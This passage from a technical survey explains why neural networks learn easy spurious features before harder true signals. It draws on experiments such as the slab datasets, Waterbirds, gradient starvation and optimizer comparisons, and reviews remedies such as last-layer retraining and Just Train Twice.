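The neurons split into two groups because of the same cancellation that lets the network start learning the shortcut before the signal. Qiu and colleagues prove that a neuron receives no gradient towards the signal if its weights on the shortcut's coordinates are large enough compared with its weights on the signal's coordinates. In that case, the signal can never switch the neuron on or off. The neuron keeps responding to the shortcut, so the network has to learn the signal with its other neurons, and a small network may not have enough of them.

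The proof assumes that the two groups of neurons form and stay separate during training, which Qiu and colleagues expect to be hard to prove. They did find a similar split in image classifiers. It is harder to tell what a neuron responds to in these networks, so they retrained the output weights twice, once to predict the signal and once to predict the shortcut. Very few neurons received large weights both times. Such a split would explain why retraining only the last layer on balanced data can restore the signal, since the retraining mainly has to reduce the weights on neurons that respond to the shortcut.

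In the XOR theorem, the network relies completely on the shortcut before it learns anything useful about the signal. In the parity experiments, the network's early answers also followed the shortcut almost perfectly. In the staircase experiments, the network learned both features at the same time, and its early mistakes did not reliably identify the minority examples. Methods such as Just Train Twice, which use a briefly trained model's mistakes to find the minority, failed in these experiments. Qiu and colleagues found the same problem when they combined pairs of images so that the shortcut was nearly as hard to learn as the signal. They argue that the problem doesn't show up in the usual test datasets because the shortcuts in those datasets are much simpler than the signals.

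## Images that contain an easy feature and a hard one

In the XOR model, a network learned a linear shortcut long before a more accurate but harder rule. Image classifiers can favour an easy feature even when the hard one is just as accurate. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah and colleagues measured how strong this preference is, using datasets in which several features each predict every label but some need a more complicated boundary than others.

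In this section, the good solution is a network that uses both the easy feature and the hard one, so its answer doesn't depend on only one. If the easy feature is less accurate, the good solution relies mainly on the hard feature.

### One threshold or several

The easiest feature is a number between 0.1 and 1 for the positive class and between −1 and −0.1 for the negative class. One threshold separates the classes. In the harder features, the classes alternate along the number line in separate bands, called slabs. With three slabs, the negative class lies in the middle and the positive class on both sides, so a classifier needs two thresholds. Five slabs need four thresholds, and seven need six. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of thresholds it needs.

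Two of the datasets have 50 such features per example, mixed by a random rotation. A third consists of joined pairs of images. One class pairs a handwritten zero with a photograph of an automobile, and the other pairs a handwritten one with a photograph of a truck. The digit is the easy feature and the vehicle is the hard one.

To find out which features a trained network used, researchers replaced a feature in each test example with the same feature from a randomly chosen example. This keeps the feature realistic but breaks its link to the label. The scores below measure how well the network's outputs separate the classes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

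| Easy feature | Hard features | Score with easy feature randomised | Score with hard features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear | 49 with five slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One with five slabs | 49 with seven slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Each row covers several network designs. Randomising the hard features left the distribution of the networks' outputs almost unchanged, so the networks were no less confident. A network would be about as sure of its answer for a zero joined to a truck as for a zero joined to an automobile.

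The networks could learn the hard features once the easy one was removed. Trained on the same number of examples, they reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, and an image classifier called GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone. When the easy feature was present, the networks failed to learn the hard ones, even when more hard features were added. A network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on a single linear feature and did not use the 249 hard ones.

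This reliance makes the networks fragile. A small change to the easy feature made the trained networks fail, whereas an attacker would have to change many features to fool a classifier that averaged the evidence from all 50. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would fool a network on many images. On the joined images, 99.3% of the change they found fell on the digit.

### When the easy feature is less accurate

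So far, the networks had perfect accuracy on ordinary test data, and they could minimize the training loss without using the hard features. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature unreliable. In 10% of examples, they drew its value from between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label, so the best linear rule was wrong 5% of the time (λ = 0.05). Each of the other 49 features had seven slabs and still predicted every label.

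The experiment covered 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each of six networks. The best versions reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data, but only about 50% when the linear feature was randomised. Without the linear feature, networks of the same sizes reached about 100%.

Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear rule alone can reach, so the networks must have memorised many of the ambiguous examples. Learning a single seven-slab feature would have classified all of them correctly. The linear classifier that Puli and colleagues trained also memorised its exceptions, but the feature it could have used instead was also linear.

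Combining several networks didn't solve the problem, because they all relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, made the networks somewhat more resistant to such inputs, but they still didn't use the hard features. Starting from different weights had more effect. When Shah and colleagues started from a network that already used the slabs to classify, it learned to use the linear feature too but still relied partly on the slabs.

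### Why the weights on the hard feature barely grow

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The first input, x₁, equals the label y. The second, x₂, is a three-slab feature that is 0 for the negative class and 1 or −1 for the positive class. The remaining inputs are noise. The average of y·x₁ over the data is 1, but the average of y·x₂ is 0 because the positive examples with x₂ = 1 cancel those with x₂ = −1.

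Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) for an example with margin m. Every example has equal weight in the gradient until its margin reaches 1, and none after that. If a neuron's output weight is v, each step of size η changes its weight on x₁ by about ηv/2. Its weight on x₂ changes in proportion to that weight's current size, which is tiny at the start. After about 4/η steps, the weights on x₁ have brought the margins close to 1, while the weights on x₂ are still within a small factor of their starting size. Almost no gradient then remains to enlarge them.

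The cancellation resembles the one that delays learning of XOR, except that the gradient of the hinge loss is zero once the margins reach 1, while that of the logistic loss becomes small but never zero.

These results depend on data whose features the experimenters designed. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier studies used such data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define features rigorously and use the definition to establish simplicity bias in networks with one hidden layer.

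### Gradient starvation

The hard feature starts slowly because of cancellation. Saturation then makes it harder for the feature to catch up, because the gradients from examples shrink as the network classifies them well. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describing it as frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones.

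Pezeshki and colleagues, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), turned this idea into equations. They studied very wide networks, in which the weights move so little that the output is nearly a linear function of them, ŷ = Φθ. Here θ is the change in the weights since the start, and each row of Φ is the gradient of the output on one training example. Multiplying each row by the example's label, ±1, gives a matrix that splits into three parts:

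YΦ = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are the features, and the diagonal entries of S (s₁, s₂, …) are their strengths. U records how much each feature matters for each example. The network's response to feature j, written z_j, measures how much the network uses that feature. The margins are m = Uz.

Suppose training minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty of (ρ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of θ. At the best weights, example i pulls with strength αᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)), and the responses are

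z_j = (s_j²/ρ)·(U₁ⱼα₁ + U₂ⱼα₂ + …)

Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers z₂. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled, meaning that both affect the same examples. The proof uses a simplified form of the equations.

A case with two examples shows the effect without the simplification. Let the margins be m₁ = 0.95z₁ − 0.30z₂ and m₂ = 0.30z₁ + 0.95z₂. The second example depends mostly on feature 2, but feature 1 also helps to classify it. In the table, s₂² stays at 1 and ρ at 0.1 while the strength of feature 1 increases. The figures come from solving the equations above, not from the paper.

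| Squared strength of feature 1 | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 | Margin of second example | Pull of second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.07 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 0.32 | 3.36 | 0.03 |

Feature 2 is the same in every row, but the network's response to it falls by 70%. The second example has a larger margin than before, so it contributes less to the gradient, and feature 2 loses most of its gradient.

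Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which penalises the outputs instead of the weights, with a term (ρ/2)‖ŷ‖². Each margin m then converges to the solution of ρm = 1/(1 + e^m), regardless of the features' strengths. In the example, both margins become 1.63 and the response to feature 2 is 1.07 in all three rows. The losses that Puli and colleagues tested also push the margins towards a common value.

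One test of the penalty used points in the plane arranged in two interlocking crescents. When a straight line could only just separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a nearly straight boundary that passed very close to some points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and the Adam optimizer didn't change this. Adding the penalty on the outputs produced a curved boundary with a larger margin.

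The remedy may not work on the joined images. If every image contains a clear digit, a digit classifier can give all the images the same margin, so the penalty does not push it to use the vehicle as well. Also, the features in this theory are directions in the space of gradients, and any one of them might mix the digit with the vehicle.

Starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues note that ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting if the strong feature is just as reliable on new data.

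### Predictivity and availability

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) summarises experiments by Hermann and colleagues that separate a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how well the feature predicts the label. Availability covers the other properties that make a network likely to use it, such as being large or easy to compute.

Hermann and colleagues found that networks favoured easy linear features over harder non-linear ones, even when the harder ones were more predictive. In later controlled experiments, non-linear models relied on features that were easy to extract but less predictive, and deeper models did so more. In their theoretical analysis, this bias was unavoidable in ReLU networks but absent from linear models.

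The claim about linear models must depend on the setting, because Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier that relied more on a large but less accurate feature than on a small one that was always right.

Availability also explains why accuracy alone isn't enough to predict which feature a network will use. In the joined images, the digit and the vehicle both predict the label, so the feature the network uses depends on how quickly training can lower the loss using each one. That speed could depend on the optimizer, the network's design, or both.

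### Changing the optimizer

If the optimizer causes the preference, changing it should change which feature a network uses. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath tested this in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Muon, unlike SGD, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It splits the matrix of gradients G, including momentum from earlier steps, into separate directions, G = P D Qᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D records the size of the gradient in each direction. It then discards D:

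W(t+1) = W(t) − η P Qᵀ

The update is therefore equally large in every direction with a nonzero gradient. Muon approximates this because computing the exact split at every step would take too long.

The equations for a two-layer linear network show why gradient flow learns its features one by one and an idealised Muon learns them all at once. Let s be how strongly a feature is related to the target and σ how much of it the network has learned. Under gradient flow,

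dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

Under gradient descent, a feature's growth rate depends on its strength s, so the network learns strong features first. Under the idealised Muon, starting from zero, the learned strength is σ = t² until it reaches s. All features therefore grow at the same rate, and the weak ones finish first.

Suppose one feature has strength 4 and another has strength 1, and both start at σ = 0.001 under gradient flow. The strong feature is half learned at about t = 1.04, when the weak one is still below 1% of its final value. The weak one is half learned at about t = 3.45. With the idealised Muon, both reach σ = 1 at t = 1, which is the weak feature's final value but only a quarter of the strong one's.

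Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this carries over to image classifiers. They added one lit pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so the pixel and the handwriting both predicted every training label. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and then tested it on images in which the pixel was in the position for a different digit.

The network trained with SGD ended up following the handwriting more often than the pixel, while a network of the same design trained on the same data with Muon followed the pixel more often. The SGD result stayed stable over 100 passes through the data, so it doesn't seem to be a temporary stage. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover both features from either network, so both networks had learned both features but weighted them differently.

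Changing the pixel's brightness changes its availability but not its predictivity. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright, which fits the linear theory. A faint pixel is a weak feature, so SGD learns it late, while Muon learns it alongside the handwriting. A bright pixel is a strong feature, so SGD learns it first, and Muon's equal updates make the handwriting more likely to be learned. The same crossover appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

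This helps reconcile the experiment with earlier work. Vasudeva and colleagues had found that SGD's bias toward simple solutions made it perform worse than Adam. Dragutinović and colleagues point to a later comparison in which 99% of the examples contained a dominant spurious feature and Muon learned the task fastest. Equal learning should help under those conditions.

The experiment also shows that "simple" can mean either needing few thresholds or giving a strong signal. By the threshold count that Shah and colleagues use, a lit pixel is very simple, however faint it is. SGD still learned the handwriting first, although it is less simple by that count, because handwriting covers many pixels and gives a stronger signal.

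Learning features in order can help in other ways too. In one task, a linear network had to apply the same mapping between seven input formats and seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. It learned a shared mapping that worked on all 49 when trained with SGD, but with the idealised Muon it fitted the 14 and did badly on the rest.

Dragutinović and colleagues reported a similar advantage for SGD in a small transformer that learned to count in cycles. But the advantage disappeared when they switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added the usual feed-forward layers. Ordinary language models have all three, so this result may have little relevance to them.

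Pascanu and colleagues give further evidence that the optimizer matters. They trained a small network on three scrambled versions of MNIST in turn, starting from the same weights with each optimizer. When trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changes to different weights interact, the network forgot less of the earlier versions than with SGD or AdamW, and its hidden layer used fewer dimensions.

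But changing the optimizer does not always remove the preference for the easy feature. Shah and colleagues trained networks with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, each with four activation functions. In all 12 combinations, randomising the easy feature reduced the score to about 0.5. A likely reason is that the average gradient towards a slab feature is almost zero at the start of training. An optimizer can enlarge a weak gradient, but it also enlarges the noise, and here the gradient may be mostly noise.

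### Preferences that exist before training

The alternative explanation is that the network's design already favours simple functions. If so, a network should show this preference before any training. Lai and Jin describe work by Teney and colleagues, who measured the complexity of the functions computed by networks with random weights. Their measures were how rapidly the output varies, the degree of polynomial needed to match it, and how well it compresses. ReLU networks tended to compute simple functions by these measures, and the choice of activation function affected the preference.

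Suppose a very wide network has one layer of ReLU units, no biases and random weights centred on zero. Before training, its outputs on the four inputs (±1, ±1) are a random mixture of four patterns. The constant pattern accounts for 41% of their average squared size, x₁ and x₂ for 25% each, and the XOR pattern x₁x₂ for only 9%, so the network is biased towards a single input over XOR before training starts.

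The preference reverses if each unit squares its input instead:

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

No term depends on x₁ or x₂ alone, so these patterns vanish and XOR's share rises to a third, while the constant accounts for the rest. In this example, the activation function determines which feature is easy.

Lai and Jin also describe two related findings. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the functions a network is most likely to compute have low complexity. Chiang and colleagues trained networks without using gradients and reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's. If other methods find equally good solutions, gradient descent can't be the only reason networks succeed.

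This evidence is incomplete, because two networks with similar test accuracy may use different features. On the joined images, a network that classifies by the digit and one that classifies by the vehicle could both score highly on ordinary test data. Training may also change a random network's preference. In the comparison by Pakman and colleagues, gradient descent did better than typical solutions that fitted the same data, so training had an effect beyond that of the network's design.

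An earlier result links the two explanations. Shah and colleagues describe experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which training increased a network's reliance on useful features that could already be partly read from the untrained network. Similarly, in the equations for gradient starvation, the strengths s₁ and s₂ come from the gradients at the starting weights, so they depend on the network's design and the data. Training then determines how those strengths turn into responses. On this account, the design makes some features easier to learn than others, and the optimizer can increase or reduce that difference.

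Three experiments would help to separate the causes:

- Find networks that fit the joined images by a method that doesn't use gradients, then randomise the digit and the vehicle in turn. If these networks also ignore the vehicle, gradient descent isn't needed to explain the preference.
- Keep the optimizer fixed and change the activation function to one that makes random networks favour more complex functions. If the network's design is responsible, reliance on the hard feature should rise.
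- Train every combination of several activation functions and optimizers from comparable starting weights, while varying the strength of the easy feature. This would show whether the two causes add up or whether one matters only in certain conditions.

The 12 combinations that Shah and colleagues tried come closest to the third experiment, but all three of their optimizers use gradients, and none of their activation functions was chosen to favour complex functions. The evidence so far supports both causes. The lit-pixel experiment shows that changing the optimizer can change which feature dominates, and the random networks show that some preference exists without any optimizer.

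### Low-frequency cues in texture images

Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature was artificial, so it was unclear whether an easy feature could also lower accuracy on ordinary test images. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that it can in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, which studied images where texture matters more than an object's outline, such as microscope images of tissue, fabric samples and photographs of the ground.

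A discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as shading across the whole picture, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The researchers removed one group of frequencies at a time from the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. In the texture datasets, networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies. On the ground photographs, the lowest group accounted for 28% of accuracy. Halving the resolution raised this to 41%, and halving it again raised it to 47%.

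They then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images and trained new networks from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. For a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, accuracy on tissue from the colon and rectum rose from 84% to 88%. The pruned images contain strictly less information than the originals, so the original networks had enough useful detail but failed to make good use of it. Accuracy also improved with other network designs, optimizers and training settings.

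Şirin and colleagues conclude that the higher frequencies predict the label better. Their results support this, but some of the gain from pruning could come from stronger high-frequency features, as well as from the loss of the misleading ones. Low frequencies carry most of an image's energy, so rescaling each pruned dataset to a standard range amplified the remaining fine detail, which should have made it easier for the network to use. Training on full images with the fine detail amplified would help to separate these effects.

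The gains were larger when conditions changed. Artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of networks trained on full images by as much as 70%. Pruning improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Blurring had mixed effects because it removes the fine detail that the new networks relied on. On photographs of everyday objects against unfamiliar backgrounds, pruning raised accuracy by 8% in one test and 4% in another.

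Low frequencies aren't always a shortcut. Removing them lowered ordinary test accuracy by about 1% on satellite and galaxy images, although it improved accuracy on corrupted versions of those images by 3% to 7%. On CIFAR-10, where the shapes of objects matter more, it improved accuracy by only 0.6%.

The researchers also got mixed results when they trained a linear classifier on top of each of several large pretrained models. On the ground photographs, pruning still improved DINOv2 by up to 1.5%, but it did not help the much larger DINOv3. CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, was much less accurate without the low frequencies. On the tissue images, a specialised model with 300 million weights reached 90%, only two points more than the pruned ResNet-50, which has about 26 million.

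## Datasets in which a few counterexamples defeat the shortcut

The joined images of digits and vehicles contained no counterexamples, because the digit always matched the label. If a dataset contains a minority group, a network that uses only the shortcut can't fit every example. To lower the loss further, the network can either learn the signal or memorise the minority examples one by one. In this section, the good solution is a network that uses the signal and is therefore about as accurate on new minority examples as on new majority ones.

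### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, the standard test for this problem, comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, on oceans or lakes, and 95% of the landbirds in forests. The rest went on the opposite background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists the sizes of the four training groups:

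| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The minority groups contain 240 of the 4,795 photographs, so λ = 0.05.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that had already learned general image features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After 300 passes through the data, the model classified every training photograph correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy on the test set was only 60.0%, but its average accuracy was 97.3% because the average weights each group by its share of the training set.

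The network first relied on the background. After one pass through the training data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, so most of the improvement on the minority came later. When a strong penalty on the weights kept the network from fitting every photograph, worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. Ordinary training therefore has to run long enough to fit the minority, and even then the network misclassifies many minority birds in new photographs.

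Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to lower the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, a method called group DRO. Without a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy rose only to 76.9% on Waterbirds and didn't rise at all on CelebA, the hair-colour task. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it hardly matters which group the method targets. With the strong penalty, the network could not fit every training example, and group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

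### Larger networks and memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied how a model's size affects its accuracy on minority groups. They weighted the loss so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks large enough to fit every training example scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a fixed network. A classifier with 90 random features had a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while those large enough to fit every training example reached 57.6% at best. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

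Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise few examples. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, λ is 0.05, and the signal is so noisy that the best rule based on it is wrong 16% of the time. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 500 minority examples, while one that uses the signal has to memorise about 1,600 examples from all the groups. A small model can't memorise either set, however, and does better on the weighted loss by using the signal. At λ = 0.2, the shortcut would require memorising 2,000 examples, more than the signal would.

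Larger models therefore do worse on the minority only if the minority is small and the shortcut is less noisy than the signal. In simulations with λ = 0.1, the best small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while large models reached about 45%. With balanced groups, large models did best. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of the result that larger models do worse for a linear classifier with many noise features, but the proof requires a minority share below about 0.0005, a hundredth of the share in Waterbirds. They acknowledge that a network may also use a shortcut for other reasons, such as the signal being more complex. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the network used the shortcut because the shortcut was larger.

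Weighting the groups doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier, so it can't fix this in a model that fits every training example. Discarding majority examples can fix it, because the signal classifier then has fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then did better on the worst group, where a large CelebA network reached 84.9% accuracy.

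Whether a larger network does harm also depends on weighting the loss. With the ordinary loss, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested this more widely by varying the width and depth of several image and language networks, and found that larger networks never did clearly worse on the worst group under ordinary training. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Networks trained from random weights showed no such gain, so the larger pretrained networks probably benefited from learning better features in pretraining.

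### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may still have learned what a waterbird looks like. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by replacing the background of each test photograph with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training photographs on the typical background | Ordinary test photographs | Birds on grey |
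|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without the background, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well. A network's output for a photograph was also roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A network misclassifies a waterbird on land when the background's contribution outweighs the bird's, as in the linear classifier of the cow-and-camel example.

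This suggests retraining only the last layer, which takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained a new last layer on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, slightly above the 91.4% they list for group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. It rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The gains were smaller on two language tasks, from 65.9% to 74.7% and from 55.6% to 70.1%.

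Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected, since the background helps on photographs like those in the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for linear regression.

The ResNet-50 may have learned to recognize birds from ImageNet before it was trained on Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from random weights on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. One half showed a digit, 0 or 1, and the other half showed a harder feature, such as a car or a truck. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new last layer trained on the frozen network's features could still identify a second digit or an item of clothing with high accuracy, but it was less accurate on vehicles. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of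 the training images, a new last layer could identify the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

A few counterexamples don't always defeat the shortcut. In the slab experiments, the linear feature was wrong for 5% of examples, yet the networks hardly used the slabs.

Last-layer retraining also needs minority examples in the retraining data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) omits the method from its comparison on data without a minority group, where earlier work had shown that it fails. The paper's method trains image-text models beforehand to ignore backgrounds, and keeps worst-group accuracy above 90% even when every waterbird in the training set is on water. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can raise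 worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training example takes a lot of work. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, instead use a network's mistakes to find likely minority examples. They train a first network briefly and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on the whole dataset, with each of those examples repeated many times.

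The method assumes that the first network fits the shortcut before it fits the minority. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of its mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, and average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

More than half of the mistakes on the list were photographs that fit the shortcut. The reported rates imply about 257 mistakes, of which 49 were waterbirds on land, about 69 were landbirds on water, and about 136 were waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassified the waterbirds on water because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. Repeating these photographs also helped, since leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Part of the method's success therefore comes from correcting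 the imbalance between the two kinds of bird.

In Just Train Twice, replacing each misclassified photograph with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the group mattered far more than the particular photograph. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to select a small training set, found a larger effect from the choice of examples. With the number of photographs from each group fixed, selecting easy ones gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.0%, and selecting difficult ones gave 52.2%. The two findings are compatible because a random swap leaves the average difficulty about the same, and because the second network in Just Train Twice still trains on the full dataset.

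If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the minority and leaves few mistakes to collect. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes worked well. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and other settings using a validation set with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. A tenth of the validation set, 119 photographs, was enough to choose good settings, but a twentieth was not.

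LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that nobody had justified the assumptions behind these methods in theory. Just Train Twice relies on the network learning the shortcut faster than the signal, while last-layer retraining relies on the network having learned both. Their XOR theorem supports the first assumption in its setting. It also describes a period in which the second would fail, because the hidden layer's signal weights are still tiny and little of the signal would reach a new last layer. Qiu and colleagues found that the first assumption fails when the shortcut is almost as hard to learn as the signal.

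### Shortcut saturation

The remedies described so far all give the minority more weight. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports tasks on which networks learned the true rule more often when the minority was smaller. Each input is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. In the main task, the label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. In a second task, the shortcut is whether the first number is odd or even.

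They trained transformers with one or two layers, and one or two attention heads per layer, on 16,384 sequences for 15,000 passes. An attention head is the part of a transformer that gathers information from other positions in the sequence. They ran each design 30 times with different starting weights. A run succeeded if the network at some point correctly classified all 2,048 test sequences, all of which contradicted the shortcut. The table gives success rates on the main task.

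| Network | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At λ = 0.5 the shortcut is right only half the time, so it is useless. Two-layer networks did worst at this value and best at λ = 0.1, while one-layer networks mostly did the opposite. When the first number was the shortcut, the success rate of two-layer networks with two heads again rose from 0% to 77%, while one-layer networks did best at λ = 0.3.

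Two further tasks used the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, so a useless shortcut is right a third of the time. When the shortcut was the first number, two-layer networks with two heads succeeded in 0% of runs at that rate, 90% when it was right half the time, and 93% when it was right only 15% of the time. Making the shortcut right less often than chance therefore helped as much as making it right more often.

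Chou and Hoang propose that saturation is responsible. The network first learns the shortcut, and at λ = 0.1 its accuracy becomes nearly perfect on the majority and drops towards zero on the minority. The majority examples are then saturated, so the gradient from the minority dominates and pushes the network towards the true rule. In the successful two-layer runs, accuracy on the minority recovered after between a few hundred and more than 10,000 passes.

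Chou and Hoang's measurements of attention fit this sequence of events. At λ = 0.1, the one-layer, one-head networks ended with 99% of their attention on the largest number. In two-layer networks with two heads, the figure was 22% in successful runs and 62% in failed ones. A head that supported the true rule first appeared after about 960 passes on average in networks with two heads, compared with about 3,200 in those with one. Chou and Hoang suggest that one head learned the shortcut, which allowed the other to learn the rule.

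The gradient measurements are weaker evidence. At the end of training with λ = 0.1, the average minority gradient was 8.8 times as large as the average majority gradient in one-layer networks with one head, and 16.8 times as large in two-layer networks with two heads. But we should expect a ratio of 9 from any network that has settled on the shortcut, because the two groups' total gradients then balance, as they did in the two-weight classifier. By the same reasoning, the ratio should be 2.3 at λ = 0.3 and 1 at λ = 0.5. The one-layer, one-head networks had ratios of 2.4 and 1.0, so their gradients had balanced and the minority was not dominating training.

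The ratio of 16.8 exceeds the balance point, though it varied widely between runs. It also comes from the end of training, when most of these networks had already learned the rule, so it may be a result of their success. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

Saturation also can't easily explain why λ = 0.1 beats λ = 0.5. In the XOR analysis, a shortcut weakens the pull towards the signal when it is saturated but not when it is useless, as it is at λ = 0.5, so the balanced data should do best.

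A different explanation is that the shortcut teaches the network part of the true rule. To work out whether a sum is odd, a network has to identify which of the numbers are odd, and both shortcuts require this for one number. The staircase rules that Qiu and colleagues studied are easy to learn for a similar reason. Chou and Hoang measured how well attention heads distinguished odd from even numbers, with a highest possible score of 0.867. In two-layer networks with two heads, the score was 0.80 when the shortcut was at its strongest with λ = 0.1, but 0.29 at the corresponding point with λ = 0.5. This explanation would also account for why a shortcut that is usually wrong helps, since it still depends on the remainder of one number. One could test the explanation with a shortcut unrelated to arithmetic, such as an extra symbol that matches the label 90% of the time. If saturation is the cause,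 that shortcut should help as well.

When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, two-layer networks with two heads succeeded in all ten runs even at λ = 0.5, so imbalance isn't always necessary. With the largest number as the shortcut and remainders of 3, a one-layer network did best, with a 50% success rate, and no two-layer network exceeded 27%. With a stronger penalty on the weights, 21 of 30 runs at λ = 0.1 succeeded at some point, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to the shortcut.

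On Waterbirds, balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, probably because the pretrained network already had useful features for birds and didn't need the background to learn them. Chou and Hoang did not test methods that rebalance the data, and their result is no reason to avoid such methods on this dataset.

### Minority share, capacity and training time

The XOR theorem seems to contradict these results, since it has the shortcut suppressing the signal. The conditions differ in several ways.

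| Case | Minority share | Network | Training time | Result on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR theorem | Shrinks faster than 1/log d | One hidden layer, many neurons | At most about log(d)/η steps | Accuracy near 0% |
| Sum task | 0.1 | One-layer transformer | 15,000 passes | 1 of 60 runs succeeded |
| Sum task | 0.1 | Two-layer transformer | 15,000 passes | 39 of 60 runs succeeded |
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1 pass | Worst-group accuracy 6.7% |
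| Waterbirds | 0.05 | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 300 passes | Worst-group accuracy 60.0% |

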